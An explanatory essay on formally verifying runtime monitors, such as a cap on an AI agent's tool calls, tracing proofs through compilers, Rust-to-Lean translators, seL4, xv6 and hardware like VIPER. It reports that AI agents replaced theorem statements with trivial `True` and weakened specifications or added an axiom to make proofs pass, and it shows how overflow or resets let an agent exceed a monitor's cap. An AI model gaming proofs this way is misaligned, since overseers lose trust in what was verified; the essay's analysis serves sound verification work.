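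The model uses real numbers, but the monitor uses 32-bit integers, so overflow is a danger here too. VeriPhy represents each real number by a lower and an upper bound. It adds 32-bit numbers in 64 bits, where the sum always fits, and records any result too big for 32 bits as infinity. A comparison can come out true, false or unknown, and the monitor takes the safe action if the check on a decision is unknown. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle that anything that comes out true in this arithmetic is also true of the real numbers. An 8-bit call counter built this way would go from 255 to infinity instead of 0, so the monitor would start refusing calls too early instead of never refusing them.

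Four proofs connect the model to the machine code:

1. The monitored system is safe in the mathematical model. This proof is in KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that combine software and physics.
2. The bounded integer arithmetic is sound (Isabelle).
3. A CakeML program implements the monitored system (HOL4).
4. The machine code behaves as the CakeML program does (CakeML's compiler theorem).

Together they show that the system is in a safe state when the monitor stops normally. This assumes that the sensors and motors behave as specified, that the program does not run out of memory, and that it has not reported a violation.

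Users must still trust the kernels of HOL4 and Isabelle, the hand translation of definitions between them, a small parser for exported proofs, and the software that solves arithmetic problems in the safety proof. They must also trust the drivers for the sensors and motors, and whatever prevents the unverified controller from overwriting the monitor's memory.

In tests on a small commercial robot, each cycle of sensing, deciding and acting took 180–220 milliseconds, most of it spent communicating with the distance sensor through a Python driver. At its top speed of 25 centimetres a second, the robot can travel εV = 5.5 centimetres in a 220-millisecond cycle. Bohrer and colleagues ran a faulty controller that accelerated to full speed near the obstacle. The monitor took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it.

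### What generated code costs

At 4,000 events a second, VeriMon spends a quarter of a millisecond on each event, which is negligible next to the time a language model takes to produce a tool call. Speed could matter more at a gateway that serves thousands of agents, and it has mattered in operating systems. Monniaux and Six (2021), in *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination*, report that seL4 was too slow when compiled with CompCert, which optimises less than GCC or clang.

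Generated functional code can also pause unpredictably while the runtime reclaims memory. VeriPhy forces a full clean-up after every cycle to keep its timing regular. Pancake has no automatic memory management, and the network driver that Zhao and colleagues wrote in it ran almost as fast as the C version.

Maintenance takes a lot of work because developers have to change the definitions and repair the proofs before they can generate new code. A fix made directly in the generated code would be unproved, and the next run of the extractor would overwrite it. In CompCert, the step that replaces a function call with the function's body has about 560 lines of code and 2,100 lines of proof. Only 13% of the original compiler's Rocq code implemented the compiler, and the rest was specification and proof.

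Few engineers can do this work, although better tools help. Someone with no experience of verification ported the Pancake driver from C and verified it, and the verification took about three person-months. But the driver's proofs are largely automatic, and experts had already verified the compiler.

AI agents are quickly changing how much work this takes. The first version of CompCert took about three person-years. In 2026, one expert directing a team of agents ported its verified core to Lean in about six weeks, and gave technical direction in only three of 1,071 interventions. Wang and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve the compiler in each language, Lean and Rocq. Programs compiled with the new Lean version ran in 11.7% less time than those compiled with the original CompCert, and programs compiled with the new Rocq version ran in 2.3% less. Both new versions kept the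 correctness theorem. One trial in each language is too few to show that Lean caused the difference, but the agents can evidently optimise verified code and repair its proofs.

During the port, the agents made a different kind of mistake by replacing theorem statements with `True`, which is trivial to prove. The first audit found 1,091 such theorems, in files that Lean had built without errors. A team that lets agents maintain its monitor may therefore need fewer people who can write proofs, but it still needs someone to check that the theorem statements are the right ones.

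## Proving that the delivered code matches the specification

The theorem behind a verified compiler covers every program the compiler accepts, but a team that ships one monitor needs a proof only for that monitor. In translation validation, an ordinary compiler translates the monitor, and a separate tool then tries to prove that the output matches the input. The proof should fail if a compiler bug has affected the monitor, while bugs that affect only other programs don't matter.

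The team has to repeat the proof whenever the monitor changes, so the proof needs to be automatic. Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier for this. It checks the C code that Copilot's compiler generates from NASA's monitors. Their industrial budget could not cover a project on the scale of CompCert.

### The thermostat monitor

The running example is a thermostat. A sensor reports the temperature as a byte, from 0 for −50 °C to 255 for 100 °C. The monitor averages the last five temperatures, turns the heating on if the average is below 18 °C, and turns it off if the average is above 21 °C. It starts with five made-up temperatures of 19.5 °C so that it always has five values to average. If the first two readings are 150 and 95 (about 38.2 °C and 5.9 °C), the average rises to 23.2 °C, which turns the heating off, and then falls to 20.5 °C.

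In Copilot, the temperatures form a stream, an infinite sequence with one value for each time step. A C program can't store an infinite sequence. The generated code keeps five values in a ring buffer, an array in which each new value overwrites the oldest. At each step it compares the average with the two limits and then does the equivalent of this:

```c
buf[idx] = celsius(temperature);
idx = (idx + 1) % 5;
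```

CopilotVerifier turns both programs into logical formulas. The compiler Clang first translates the C program into LLVM code, its intermediate language. A simulator called Crucible then runs one step of that code on symbols that stand for any possible values, and records what the memory contains afterwards.

Let s(n) be the nth value of the stream. After n steps, the two programs are in matching states if

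buf[(idx + i) mod 5] = s(n + i) for i = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that would make a formula false, must then establish three things:

1. The starting states match.
2. If the states match before a step, they match after it.
3. In matching states, both programs trigger the same alarms with the same values.

The second takes the most work. Suppose the states match after n steps. The C program overwrites buf[idx] and moves the index on by one. Four of the five equations for the next step hold because their buffer entries have not changed and are now one place closer to the front. The fifth concerns buf[(idx + 5) mod 5], which is buf[idx], the entry just written. It holds because the program wrote the temperature read at step n, and the stream defines s(n + 5) as that same temperature.

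The solver has five goals to prove for the starting state and 44 for the step. Of those 44, ten compare stored values, thirty check that the program stays within the bounds of its arrays, and four compare the alarms. The induction that extends these results to runs of any length is the same for every monitor, and people did it once, without the solver.

For every sequence of inputs, both programs therefore call the same alarm functions with the same arguments at every time step, and one crashes only if the other does. This is a bisimulation, meaning a simulation in both directions, so the C program raises no extra alarms and misses none. It also can't hang, because the generated code contains no loops or recursion.

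This check would reject the 8-bit call counter at the second goal. Suppose the specification uses a 16-bit counter and the C code an 8-bit one. The solver searches for a count at which a single step makes the two counters differ, and finds 255. It doesn't have to work through 255 calls first, because it starts from an arbitrary pair of matching states. But if the specification also used 8 bits, the check would pass, because Copilot's integers have fixed sizes and both counters would wrap in the same way. Only a proof of the cap itself would then expose the error.

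### What CopilotVerifier found and what it leaves out

Scott and colleagues tried the verifier on the examples in Copilot's own test suite and found bugs in the compiler, citing eight reports of them. Some made the C code access memory incorrectly, some produced wrong C, and some gave an operation a different meaning in the two languages. For example, `signum`, which returns the sign of a number, should return 0 for 0, but the generated C returned 1. Copilot's developers have fixed all these bugs. The developers also use property-based testing, but Scott and colleagues think it would probably have missed some of the memory errors.

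In one case study, the verifier checked a monitor that warns when a drone comes too close to another aircraft. The solver took less than a second to prove the main property, that the C code raises the alarm exactly when the specification does. Other verified monitors flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, where they warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The equivalence proof does not cover running time or memory use, so the team had to test these separately to support the flights.

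The project took just under a year. The verifier has 1,854 lines of code, and the team added 871 lines to an existing Copilot library. The code could be this small because Crucible and the solvers already existed.

The aircraft proof was quick partly because the solver did no floating-point arithmetic. By default, CopilotVerifier treats each floating-point operation as an unknown function and shows only that both programs apply the same operations to the same values in the same order. This method can't approve a wrong translation, but it can reject a correct one. For example, if the specification divides 150 by 255 at run time and Clang computes the quotient at compile time, the formulas no longer match.

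Correct programs can also fail verification when the solver doesn't take their earlier steps into account. One example program reads from a two-element array at a position that alternates between 1 and 0. A solver that starts from an arbitrary state cannot rule out an out-of-bounds position such as 7. The user can declare that the position is always less than 2, but the verifier then assumes this without proving it.

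A larger gap lies between the LLVM code and the deployed binary. CopilotVerifier runs Clang without optimisation because the optimiser may remove arrays that the check relies on. Users may then deploy a binary built with optimisation, or even with another compiler, and no proof connects that binary to the code the solver examined. Scott and colleagues accept this because Clang is well tested and the generated C is simple, though they may later use CompCert for this step. They also trust that Crucible models LLVM correctly, that their own encoding captures Copilot's meaning, and that the hand-written alarm functions do not overwrite the monitor's memory.

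### Monitors that come with annotations

A compiler can also make the proof easier by generating annotations along with the code. *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) describes such a compiler, built on RTLola, a framework for a stream language similar to Copilot. It produces a Rust program with annotations that describe what each function requires and guarantees, and what remains true each time the main loop repeats. A separate verifier, Prusti, then tries to prove every annotation using the Viper toolkit and an SMT solver.

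The meaning of a Lola specification depends on the whole history of each stream, but the monitor keeps only the last few values. The compiler therefore adds a "ghost memory" that stores the whole history. The monitor writes to it but never reads from it, so developers can delete it after the proof without changing what the monitor does. The main annotation states that the values in working memory equal the latest values in the ghost memory. For the 300-call monitor, the ghost memory would be the list of all verdicts so far, and the annotation would state that the counter equals the number of "allow" verdicts in the list. The proof about the Lean model relied on the same claim.

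Compilation took less than ten milliseconds, but verification was slow and unpredictable. Over 20 runs each, the median verification time was 225 seconds for a short specification that monitors a drone's altitude and about 15 minutes for one that monitors network traffic, though one run of the network specification took nearly 90 minutes. A third specification, which detects the phases of a drone's flight, failed verification because of a real flaw: it divided by a sensor reading that could be zero. Finkbeiner and colleagues rewrote it without division. Four runs then succeeded, two had not finished after three hours, and four crashed or reported that some annotations might not hold.

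The compiler generates both the code and the annotations. If it mistranslates the specification, the same mistake could appear in both, and Viper would confirm that they agree. CopilotVerifier is less exposed to this because a separate library interprets the specification.

### Proofs that reach the binary

The developers of seL4 wrote their C by hand, so they had no generator to supply annotations. They proved in Isabelle that the C code refines an executable design and that the design refines an abstract specification of the kernel. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

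In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein extended the proofs down to the compiled kernel by applying translation validation. Their tool converts the C functions and the machine code into a common form, and solvers compare them one function at a time. The tool uses the same formal meaning of C as the earlier proofs, so its results can be combined with theirs. Heiser could not be sure that CompCert's results could be combined with the proofs in this way.

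Verifying the kernel took a lot of human work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports about 165,000 lines of refinement proof for 8,700 lines of C. When the developers added a new way for programs to reply to messages, re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year.

A more direct approach is to ignore the source code and prove a theorem about the binary. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) does this for xv6, a small teaching operating system, using proofs written by AI agents. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions. The theorem describes what those instructions do on a formal model of a RISC-V processor, so users don't have to trust the compiler, assembler or linker. The theorem also covers several user programs. For example, if someone types `echo hello world`, the system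 can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. Like the 300-call cap, this is a safety property, so a system that printed nothing would also satisfy it.

The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program, although people had been using xv6 for years. One of the bugs was another counter overflow. The kernel counts each file's names, and giving a file enough names made the count overflow. Deleting one of those names then crashed the system.

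Another bug was in the processor model, which RISC-V's standards body has adopted. In the model, one processor core could accidentally restore a memory mapping that another had cancelled. The researchers noticed the bug because they could not finish a proof about the mappings. An error that made a proof easier would have been harder to notice, and any proof about a binary depends on a model of this kind. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also trust a Python script that copies the binary into Rocq, and their own models of shared memory and devices, which they tested against an emulator and other implementations.

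### Carrying hand-written Rust into Lean

Many production monitors are hand-written in languages such as Rust. To prove something about that code in a proof assistant, engineers need a version of it in the proof assistant's language. If they write that version themselves, the translation is again unchecked. Tools such as Aeneas and hax generate the version automatically.

Aeneas translates each function from the Rust compiler's intermediate form into a Lean function. This is easier with Rust than with C because Rust doesn't let one part of a program read or change data while another part can change it. A function that modifies an array in place can therefore become a Lean function that takes an array and returns a new one, with no pointers to reason about. The Lean function either returns a result, stops with an error, or never finishes. An engineer then states a theorem that relates this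 function to the specification.

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company uses Aeneas on its main cryptographic library. Microsoft has released complete proofs for its Rust implementations of ML-KEM and the SHA-3 hash function, and preview builds of Windows already run this code. AI agents write many of the proofs. The engineers keep the Lean specification as close as possible to the wording of the published standard, so that reviewers can compare the two line by line, and they run the specification on the standard's official test cases. Either check might have caught the mistakes in Cryspen's ML-KEM specification.

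The library contains different code for Intel and Arm processors. Microsoft's tools translate each version and combine the results. Aeneas can't process some functions that use special processor instructions, so people write short Lean specifications of those functions, which they review and then trust.

In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe in more detail how people and AI divided the work. They applied Aeneas and hax to eight pieces of cryptographic code, mostly from Plonky3, a Rust library for proofs that let one computer convince another that it ran a program correctly. They used two AI systems, Aristotle and Aleph, to search for Lean proofs.

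Their running example is a function that takes the smallest of three limits to decide how much to shrink a problem in each round of a protocol. In February 2026, Aleph proved two theorems, which state that the result never exceeds the configured maximum or the distance to the final size. Four other theorems about the same translation still had `sorry` in place of a proof when the paper appeared in May. *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, from Runtime Verification, where all three researchers work, lists six complete theorems about a version of the function translated with Aeneas.

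The most substantial result concerns a step that combines two values of a polynomial modulo a prime p. The Rust code for this step performs 13 operations on 64-bit integers. Klaus and colleagues proved that if every input is less than p and p² is at most 2⁶⁴ − 1, none of the operations overflows and the output matches an independent mathematical definition. These conditions ensure that the product of any two inputs fits in 64 bits.

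The AI provers did well on branches, simple inequalities and routine steps. People wrote the specifications, found the facts that stay true throughout each loop, chose the algebraic results to use, and decided what to assume about outside code. Klaus and colleagues concluded that the AI made them more productive but did not fundamentally change the work. But two theorems are a small sample, and AI provers have improved since February.

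The team also had to rewrite some of the code, because Aeneas could not translate the production version of the polynomial step, which works with many number types. They wrote and verified a simpler Rust version for 64-bit integers. They describe the two versions as equivalent, but the Lean proof covers only the simpler one, so that equivalence is unchecked.

### The translator joins the trusted base

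Even when a tool translates the production code itself, the proof is about the translation. Lean's kernel checks the proof, but it cannot check whether Aeneas or hax translated the Rust program accurately.

*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines this step in hax. Kobeissi's earlier criticism of Cryspen mainly concerned missing proofs and wrong specifications, whereas this paper is about what a completed proof covers. To translate Rust into F\*, hax rewrites the program in 35 stages. These stages preserve the program's structure in a form that F\* accepts, but nobody has proved that they preserve its meaning. Kobeissi built five examples that compile, pass functional tests and translate without warnings, yet each has a security property that the verification does not cover.

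The overflow problem also affects the 300-call monitor. Suppose an engineer writes the monitor in Rust, again with an 8-bit counter, and compares its value with 300. In the translation, adding 1 to 255 is an error that stops the program, so the translated monitor never permits more than 255 calls and the theorem about the cap is true. Rust programs also stop on overflow in debug builds. But in release builds, which companies normally ship, the counter silently returns to 0 by default, and the monitor permits calls forever despite the machine-checked proof of the cap.

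The engineer can catch this by also proving that the monitor never stops with an error, because that proof would fail at 255. Alternatively, the engineer can turn on overflow checks in the release build so that it behaves like the translation, but the software around the monitor must then treat a crash as a refusal.

Kobeissi's other examples involve these kinds of fault:

- **Loops.** If the developer has not explained why a `while` loop ends, F\* cannot use the translated loop to prove anything about its results. It can't distinguish a correct loop from one whose condition is reversed.
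- **Undefined operations.** The library that describes Rust to F\* gives no definition for 113 operations, about 19% of its integer model. For example, F\* cannot tell that rotating a number by 16 bits differs from rotating it by 15.
- **Assumptions.** Developers can add a statement that has no effect in Rust but that F\* accepts as true. If the statement contradicts the code, F\* can prove anything that follows it.

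The first two problems are less serious because they prevent F\* from proving properties that hold, so a developer who states such a property will see the proof fail. They are dangerous if the developer never states the property or tells the build to accept the module unchecked. The third works like `sorry` and requires the same precaution of searching for every unproved assumption. Overflow is the most troubling of these problems, because an honest developer can complete the proof and still ship the bug.

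Symbolic Software acknowledges that hax verifies a good deal. Where a loop has a fixed range and the arithmetic has explicit bounds, the overflow checks are real and F\* rejects code that violates its specification. The firm told hax's maintainers about the loop problem before publishing, and says a one-line change would fix it.

Cryspen, which develops hax, does not appear to have published a direct reply, but Bhargavan had already listed the verification tools among the things users must trust. Cryspen's *Core-models* also counts the translation as trusted, along with two sets of hand-written descriptions of Rust's standard library and basic operations. The company now writes most of the library descriptions in Rust so it can test them against the real library on random inputs. It also puts some tests through the translation and runs them again in Lean. The descriptions cover about 20%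 of the items in 35 of the core library's 55 modules.

In the summer of 2026, Cryspen replaced hax's own Lean translation with Aeneas. This addresses a deeper criticism from Symbolic Software, which had argued that hax starts from too early a form of the program to represent references and automatic clean-up accurately. Symbolic Software had named Aeneas as a tool that starts from a suitable form. The specifications the new version generates also require each function to return without an error, so the 8-bit counter would not meet its specification. Translation to F\* still uses the old engine.

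Translation errors also occur by accident. While porting the xv6 proofs from Rocq to Lean, an AI agent found that the tool for translating the processor model into Lean mishandled "and" and "or". The second condition should run only when the first doesn't settle the answer, but the Lean version always ran both, along with any changes they made to the processor's state. The Rocq version of the same model was correct. Translating a program or model into two proof assistants and comparing the results is a useful check on the translation tools.

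### What AI-written proofs cost

AI agents have greatly reduced the effort needed to prove things about code, although the measurements come from very different tasks. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. Human experts had spent several months proving one stage of the CertiCoq compiler correct, in about 5,300 lines. Claude Opus 4.6 proved a closely related stage in about 96 hours and 7,800 lines. People guided it but wrote none of the proofs. The agent had the human proof as a template, so the comparison somewhat favors it, but Paraskevopoulou reports that an earlier attempt to write the agent's proof by hand had stalled because it was too complicated.

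*Djinnlang* (2026) gives costs in dollars. In this system, people write a specification and an AI agent writes both the program and the proof. Two agents worked on the same three programs:

| Agent | Time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 21 hours | $1,026 |
| Codex | 33 minutes | $47 |

About $360 of Claude Code's total went to writing and proving the programs, and the rest went to making them faster. The agents' costs differ so much that neither figure reliably predicts what the next project would cost.

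Researchers have measured how much of the proof work on older human-verified code AI could have done. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a small specialised model proved 57 of 105 theorems in one part of seL4. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that another system reduced human effort on seL4 proofs by an average of 71.1% in a simulation where it received the first part of each human proof and had to finish it. In both studies, people had already broken the problem into theorems of manageable size, which is much of the work in a new project.

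Two researchers and their agents completed the xv6 project in 102 days, including the time to build the framework. The surviving logs, which omit about 9% of the sessions, contain 6,058 prompts from the researchers, with a median length of 13 words, and record 2,153 hours of agent work. About 725,000 lines of the proof development concern the kernel. That is 109 lines for each line of kernel source code, compared with 19 for seL4's refinement proofs. The xv6 proof goes down to machine instructions, and the agents often spelled out steps that a person would leave to automation, because this made the proofs faster to check.

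Agents may change maintenance even more. Recompiling xv6 after a small edit can alter instructions and addresses throughout the binary, which breaks many proofs. Each time, an agent repaired them within several hours. The edits were mostly bug fixes, so this is not directly comparable with the person-year that seL4's new feature required. But few people would have been willing to do such repairs by hand.

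These results weaken the economic case for leaving a monitor's code unverified. The refinement proof for the corrected 300-call monitor has only two cases. Cedar's Rust code is more than twice as long as xv6, but xv6 was not designed for verification either, so verifying a program of Cedar's size now looks feasible.

Deciding what to prove is still slow. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that changes to specifications took longest, because each one affected many files. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof, until the researchers discarded its work and gave it a more precise goal. Three parts of the project took three attempts each. Early on, agents also weakened specifications to make them easier to prove, and one failed to notice a bug and worked around it by changing the kernel and adding an axiom.

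Near the end, the researchers asked an agent to archive the notes for finished tasks, expecting everything to be done. The agent replied that one task was incomplete. Rocq had accepted a correct proof of the theorem that files survive a power failure, but the theorem assumed that the machine restarted with a fresh disk each time, so it didn't cover the files that were on the disk when the power failed. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

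## When the monitor is built in hardware

The xv6 proof extends down to machine instructions, but it assumes that the processor executes them correctly. An engineer can also build the monitor as a circuit instead of a program. Its correctness then depends on the tools and factories that turn a circuit description into a chip, rather than on a compiler and an operating system.

### Why anyone would use a circuit

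The main reason to build a monitor in hardware is to separate it from the software it checks. VeriPhy's users have to trust that something stops the unverified controller from overwriting the monitor's memory. A hardware monitor keeps its state in its own registers, which software can change only if a designer has provided a way to do it.

The other reason to use hardware is timing. Checking the 300-call cap takes one comparison and one addition, which a circuit can do in a single clock cycle every time. No scheduler or memory clean-up can delay the result, so the surrounding system is less likely to time out and let the call through.

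A hardware monitor receives bits on wires rather than tool calls. On a network link it can count packets, but if the traffic is encrypted it cannot identify which packets belong to a call that the rule covers. Mistakes are also more expensive to fix than in software. Cohn points out in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that correcting a chip can mean manufacturing it again. An FPGA avoids this expense because its owner can change the circuit by loading a file called a bitstream, but anyone else who can load a bitstream can remove the monitor.

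### From specification to chip

In Verilog, the RTL for the cap could look like this:

```verilog
reg [8:0] n;
wire deny = (n >= 300);

always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset) n <= 0;
  else if (request && !deny) n <= n + 1;
```

The register `n` has nine bits, enough to count to 511. At each clock tick, the circuit adds 1 to `n` if it receives a request and does not refuse it. Synthesis turns this design into gates and flip-flops, memory cells that hold one bit each. Other tools then place the gates and route the wires. The result is either a layout for manufacturing a chip or a bitstream for configuring an FPGA.

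Although the counter is wide enough, a mistake at almost any step can bring back the fault of the 8-bit version. Verilog's width rules make the RTL itself easy to get wrong. Suppose a designer splits the count between two 8-bit registers, `a` and `b`, which hold 200 and 100. In `a + b >= 300`, Verilog widens the addition to match the number 300, so the sum is 300 and the monitor refuses the call. In `{a + b} >= 300`, the braces limit the addition to 8 bits, so the sum is 44 and the monitor allows the call. Lööw and Myreen, in *A Proof-Producing Translator for Verilog Development in HOL*, call the rule behind this difference one of the language's many idiosyncrasies.

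The layout can cause the same fault. When the count goes from 255 to 256, all nine bits change, and the top bit depends on a carry from the other eight. If that carry arrives after the clock tick, the top bit stays at 0 while the other eight return to 0, so the count starts again from 0. A manufacturing defect that holds the top bit's flip-flop at 0 would cause this fault in every session.

If a designer writes `initial n = 0` instead of a reset, the monitor will behave correctly in simulation, but synthesis tools for custom chips generally ignore that line, so the flip-flops can power up with any value. If they hold 310, the monitor refuses every call. A working reset is also dangerous if the agent can trigger it by restarting the machine, because each restart allows 300 more calls. The theorem remains true in both cases because it is about the Lean function `step`, which has no reset.

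### VIPER

In the 1980s, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a research station of the British Ministry of Defence, designed a processor called VIPER for uses such as aviation and nuclear power plants. The designers kept it simple so that people could reason about it. It had few instructions and no interrupts, and it stopped if it detected an error. They described the processor at four levels. The top level defined the effect of each instruction, the major-state level divided instructions into steps, the block model showed components such as the arithmetic unit, and the lowest level listed the gates.

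Promotional material for the VIPER microprocessor claimed a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". NASA commissioned a review from the company Computational Logic. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) went through the evidence level by level and found no such proof.

| Link | Evidence | What was missing |
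|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state level | machine-checked proof by Avra Cohn | arithmetic, reset and time-outs |
| Top level to block model | partial analysis by Cohn in the HOL proof assistant | the final comparison of the two levels |
| Block model to gates | simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns | a proof that the patterns covered every case |
| Gates to chip | tests, and prototypes from two manufacturers | nothing that a proof could supply |

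Cohn worked at the University of Cambridge, which RSRE had hired to check the upper levels. John Cullyer, one of the designers, had already spent three weeks on a paper proof linking the top two levels. Cohn's version took six months and more than a million inference steps, and it showed that the paper proof was wrong. For example, during each fetch, the major-state description checked whether the previous instruction was legal instead of the one that had just arrived.

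Even the corrected proof established little about VIPER's calculations. The same expression represented the arithmetic unit at both levels, so the proof did not require checking that expression and would have succeeded even if it had specified subtraction where the unit should add.

The block model did describe the arithmetic, but partly in diagrams, which Cohn had to translate into logic with some guesswork. Cohn's first translation swapped the names of two lines. Cohn derived plausible results from it and noticed the mistake only later, by chance. Cohn eventually worked out what each instruction did in the block model, but did not prove that the results matched the top level. For addition, one level cut a 34-bit sum down to 32 bits and the other cut down a 33-bit sum. The two results almost obviously agree, but HOL had no library of facts about bit strings with which to prove it.

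Reset and memory time-outs did not appear in the top-level specification. Cohn therefore had to assume that nobody reset the processor during an instruction. Even if Cohn had finished the proofs, they would not have ruled out a chip that reset wrongly.

### Cohn's account of hardware proof

Cohn argued that people cannot prove theorems about a chip or a designer's intention. A proof relates a description of what the designers wanted to a description of the device, and either description may be inaccurate. This resembles Fetzer's position, but Cohn drew from it the practical conclusion that anyone who calls a device "verified" should state how detailed the verified description was, which features it left out, and what the proof assumed about normal operation.

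The errors in the major-state description never reached the chips, because manufacturers were already building them from other documents when the work at Cambridge began. Cohn saw that this weakened the case for the proof, since correcting a model does not improve the product if the model's mistakes never reach it. Cohn guessed that proofs at this level contributed only slightly to the reliability of real systems, and hoped that designers, verifiers and manufacturers would come to share one language.

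### The lawsuit

Charter Technologies had a contract to sell VIPER's software tools. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes how the company lost money as customers stayed away. Many found VIPER too slow and simple, or did not want to give up processors they knew. One defence project and a signalling system for Australian railway crossings used it. When Cullyer received a draft of the NASA review in 1989, he repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin. Charter sued the Ministry in January 1991.

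The Ministry defended the chip. According to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament, a minister said that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved", that nobody had found an error in its design, and that the Ministry was not using it in any safety-critical system. The case ended without a ruling because Charter went bankrupt. *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof* (MacKenzie, 2006) cites an email of 5 June 1991 with the subject "VIPER Lawsuit withdrawn".

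A court might have had to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. The dispute was more about the meaning of "proof" than about the facts. Brock and Hunt said that VIPER's designers had checked it unusually well by ordinary engineering standards, and they had. But a customer who read that the chip had a proof could not have known that the proof did not extend down to the arithmetic.

### Generating the RTL with a proof

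Researchers can now verify some of these links. Lööw and Myreen verified the step from a proved model to Verilog. The designer writes the circuit as a function in the proof assistant HOL4, and a tool translates it into Verilog. On each run, the tool also proves that the Verilog behaves as the function does. Properties of the function then carry over to the Verilog automatically.

Their example counts pulses in an 8-bit register and sets a flag when the count passes 10. They prove that if pulses never stop coming, the circuit eventually sets the flag. The register's width is part of the HOL4 function, so an attempt to prove that an 8-bit counter enforces the 300-call cap would fail in HOL4, before any Verilog existed. The theorem about the flag holds for every initial value, so it doesn't depend on the circuit being reset to a particular state.

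The method also works on larger designs. Lööw and Myreen used it for a processor of about 300 lines of Verilog that can run the CakeML compiler, so one theorem can cover a program and the RTL of the processor that runs it. Users must still trust the short function that prints the Verilog as text, the synthesis tools, and the formal description of Verilog. The formal description is a real concern because the official standard has more than 1,300 pages of English prose, and nobody can prove that a formal reading of it is right.

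Other projects start from higher-level hardware languages. MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Hardware* describes two languages embedded in Rocq. Designs in the older one, Kami, pass through an unverified compiler for Bluespec. Kami's successor, Kôika, has a verified compiler to circuits and lets designers reason about exact numbers of clock cycles.

Writing a circuit in a proof assistant doesn't provide any of this by itself. *CKTFORMALIZER* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent designs circuits in a language embedded in Lean and a compiler turns them into SystemVerilog, a newer version of Verilog. Lean rejects code that adds an 8-bit signal to a 16-bit one, but it accepts an 8-bit counter where the task needs nine bits. Two designs, a divider and a memory stack, passed all of Lean's type checks and then failed in simulation. The divider never finished, and the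 stack didn't correctly detect when it was full.

Nobody had proved anything about what those two designs computed, so they are evidence only that type checks are weak. The compiler is a separate risk. The one in the toolkit that Xiong and colleagues started from could reduce a group of bits to a single bit or a fixed width, which could turn a correct design into an incorrect circuit. They fixed this but did not verify the compiler. In a trial on 30 problems, their agent completed 19 proofs that a design matched its specification. Xiong and colleagues state that such proofs do not automatically cover the generated RTL, which they check separately by simulation and equivalence checking.

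### Importing RTL that already exists

Most hardware teams already have RTL and do not want to rewrite it in a proof assistant. *Rtl2lean* (Lyu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) translates SystemVerilog into a Lean function, also called `step`, that takes the register state and the inputs and returns the state after one clock cycle. Engineers can then prove theorems about runs of any length by induction, as in the proof of the cap.

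The tool also generates theorems. On six small open-source designs, including a keyboard controller and a data queue, it produced 403, and Lean accepted them all. That total overstates the assurance they give, because some would hold even if the tool had translated the circuit wrongly. One kind states that equal states and equal inputs give equal results, which is true of any function. Another states that an 8-bit count is below 256. Only 45 of the 403 are higher-level properties, such as that a counter keeps its value when its enable signal is off.

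Lyu and colleagues report no proof or test of the translator, so it is part of the trusted computing base, as Aeneas and hax are in software. The tool that mistranslated "and" and "or" during the xv6 work was also translating a hardware model into Lean.

### Equivalence checking

Engineers can instead compare two circuits directly, as VIPER's designers did by simulation. They needed fewer tests because some inputs do not affect the output. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so one test covers both cases. This saved a great deal of work but still left too many tests for 32-bit arithmetic, so they checked the arithmetic unit in 4-bit slices and relied on informal argument for the logic that carried digits between slices.

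Engineers now usually give the problem to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a Boolean formula true or proves that none exist. They build a circuit called a miter, which feeds the same inputs to both circuits and joins each pair of outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 only if the two differ. If the solver proves that no input makes any XOR gate give 1, the circuits are equivalent.

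The test `n >= 300` is small enough to do by hand. In binary, 300 is 100101100. Number the bits of the count from n₈ on the left to n₀ on the right. The count is at least 300 exactly when

D = n₈ ∧ (n₇ ∨ n₆ ∨ (n₅ ∧ (n₄ ∨ (n₃ ∧ n₂)))).

Suppose the synthesis tool replaces the part A = n₅ ∧ (n₄ ∨ (n₃ ∧ n₂)) with B = (n₅ ∧ n₄) ∨ (n₅ ∧ n₃ ∧ n₂). Both are 0 when n₅ is 0, and both reduce to n₄ ∨ (n₃ ∧ n₂) when n₅ is 1. The XOR of A and B is therefore 0 for all 16 combinations of inputs, and the replacement is safe.

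Suppose the designer tries to save more gates by replacing all of D with E = n₈ ∧ n₅ ∧ n₃ ∧ n₂. Among the counts from 0 to 300, E is true only at 300, so the monitor should behave as before within that range. The solver will still find a difference at higher counts, such as 304, where D is 1 and E is 0. To get the smaller circuit accepted, the designer has to add the assumption n ≤ 300 and justify it. The Lean proof established this bound for the model, but in the circuit the bound also depends on the reset. If the flip-flops power up holding 304, the smaller circuit allows twelve calls that the original would refuse.

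For circuits with memory, the tool pairs the flip-flops and checks one clock cycle from any matching state. This is the step condition of a forward simulation. The check becomes harder if synthesis has changed how the circuit stores its count.

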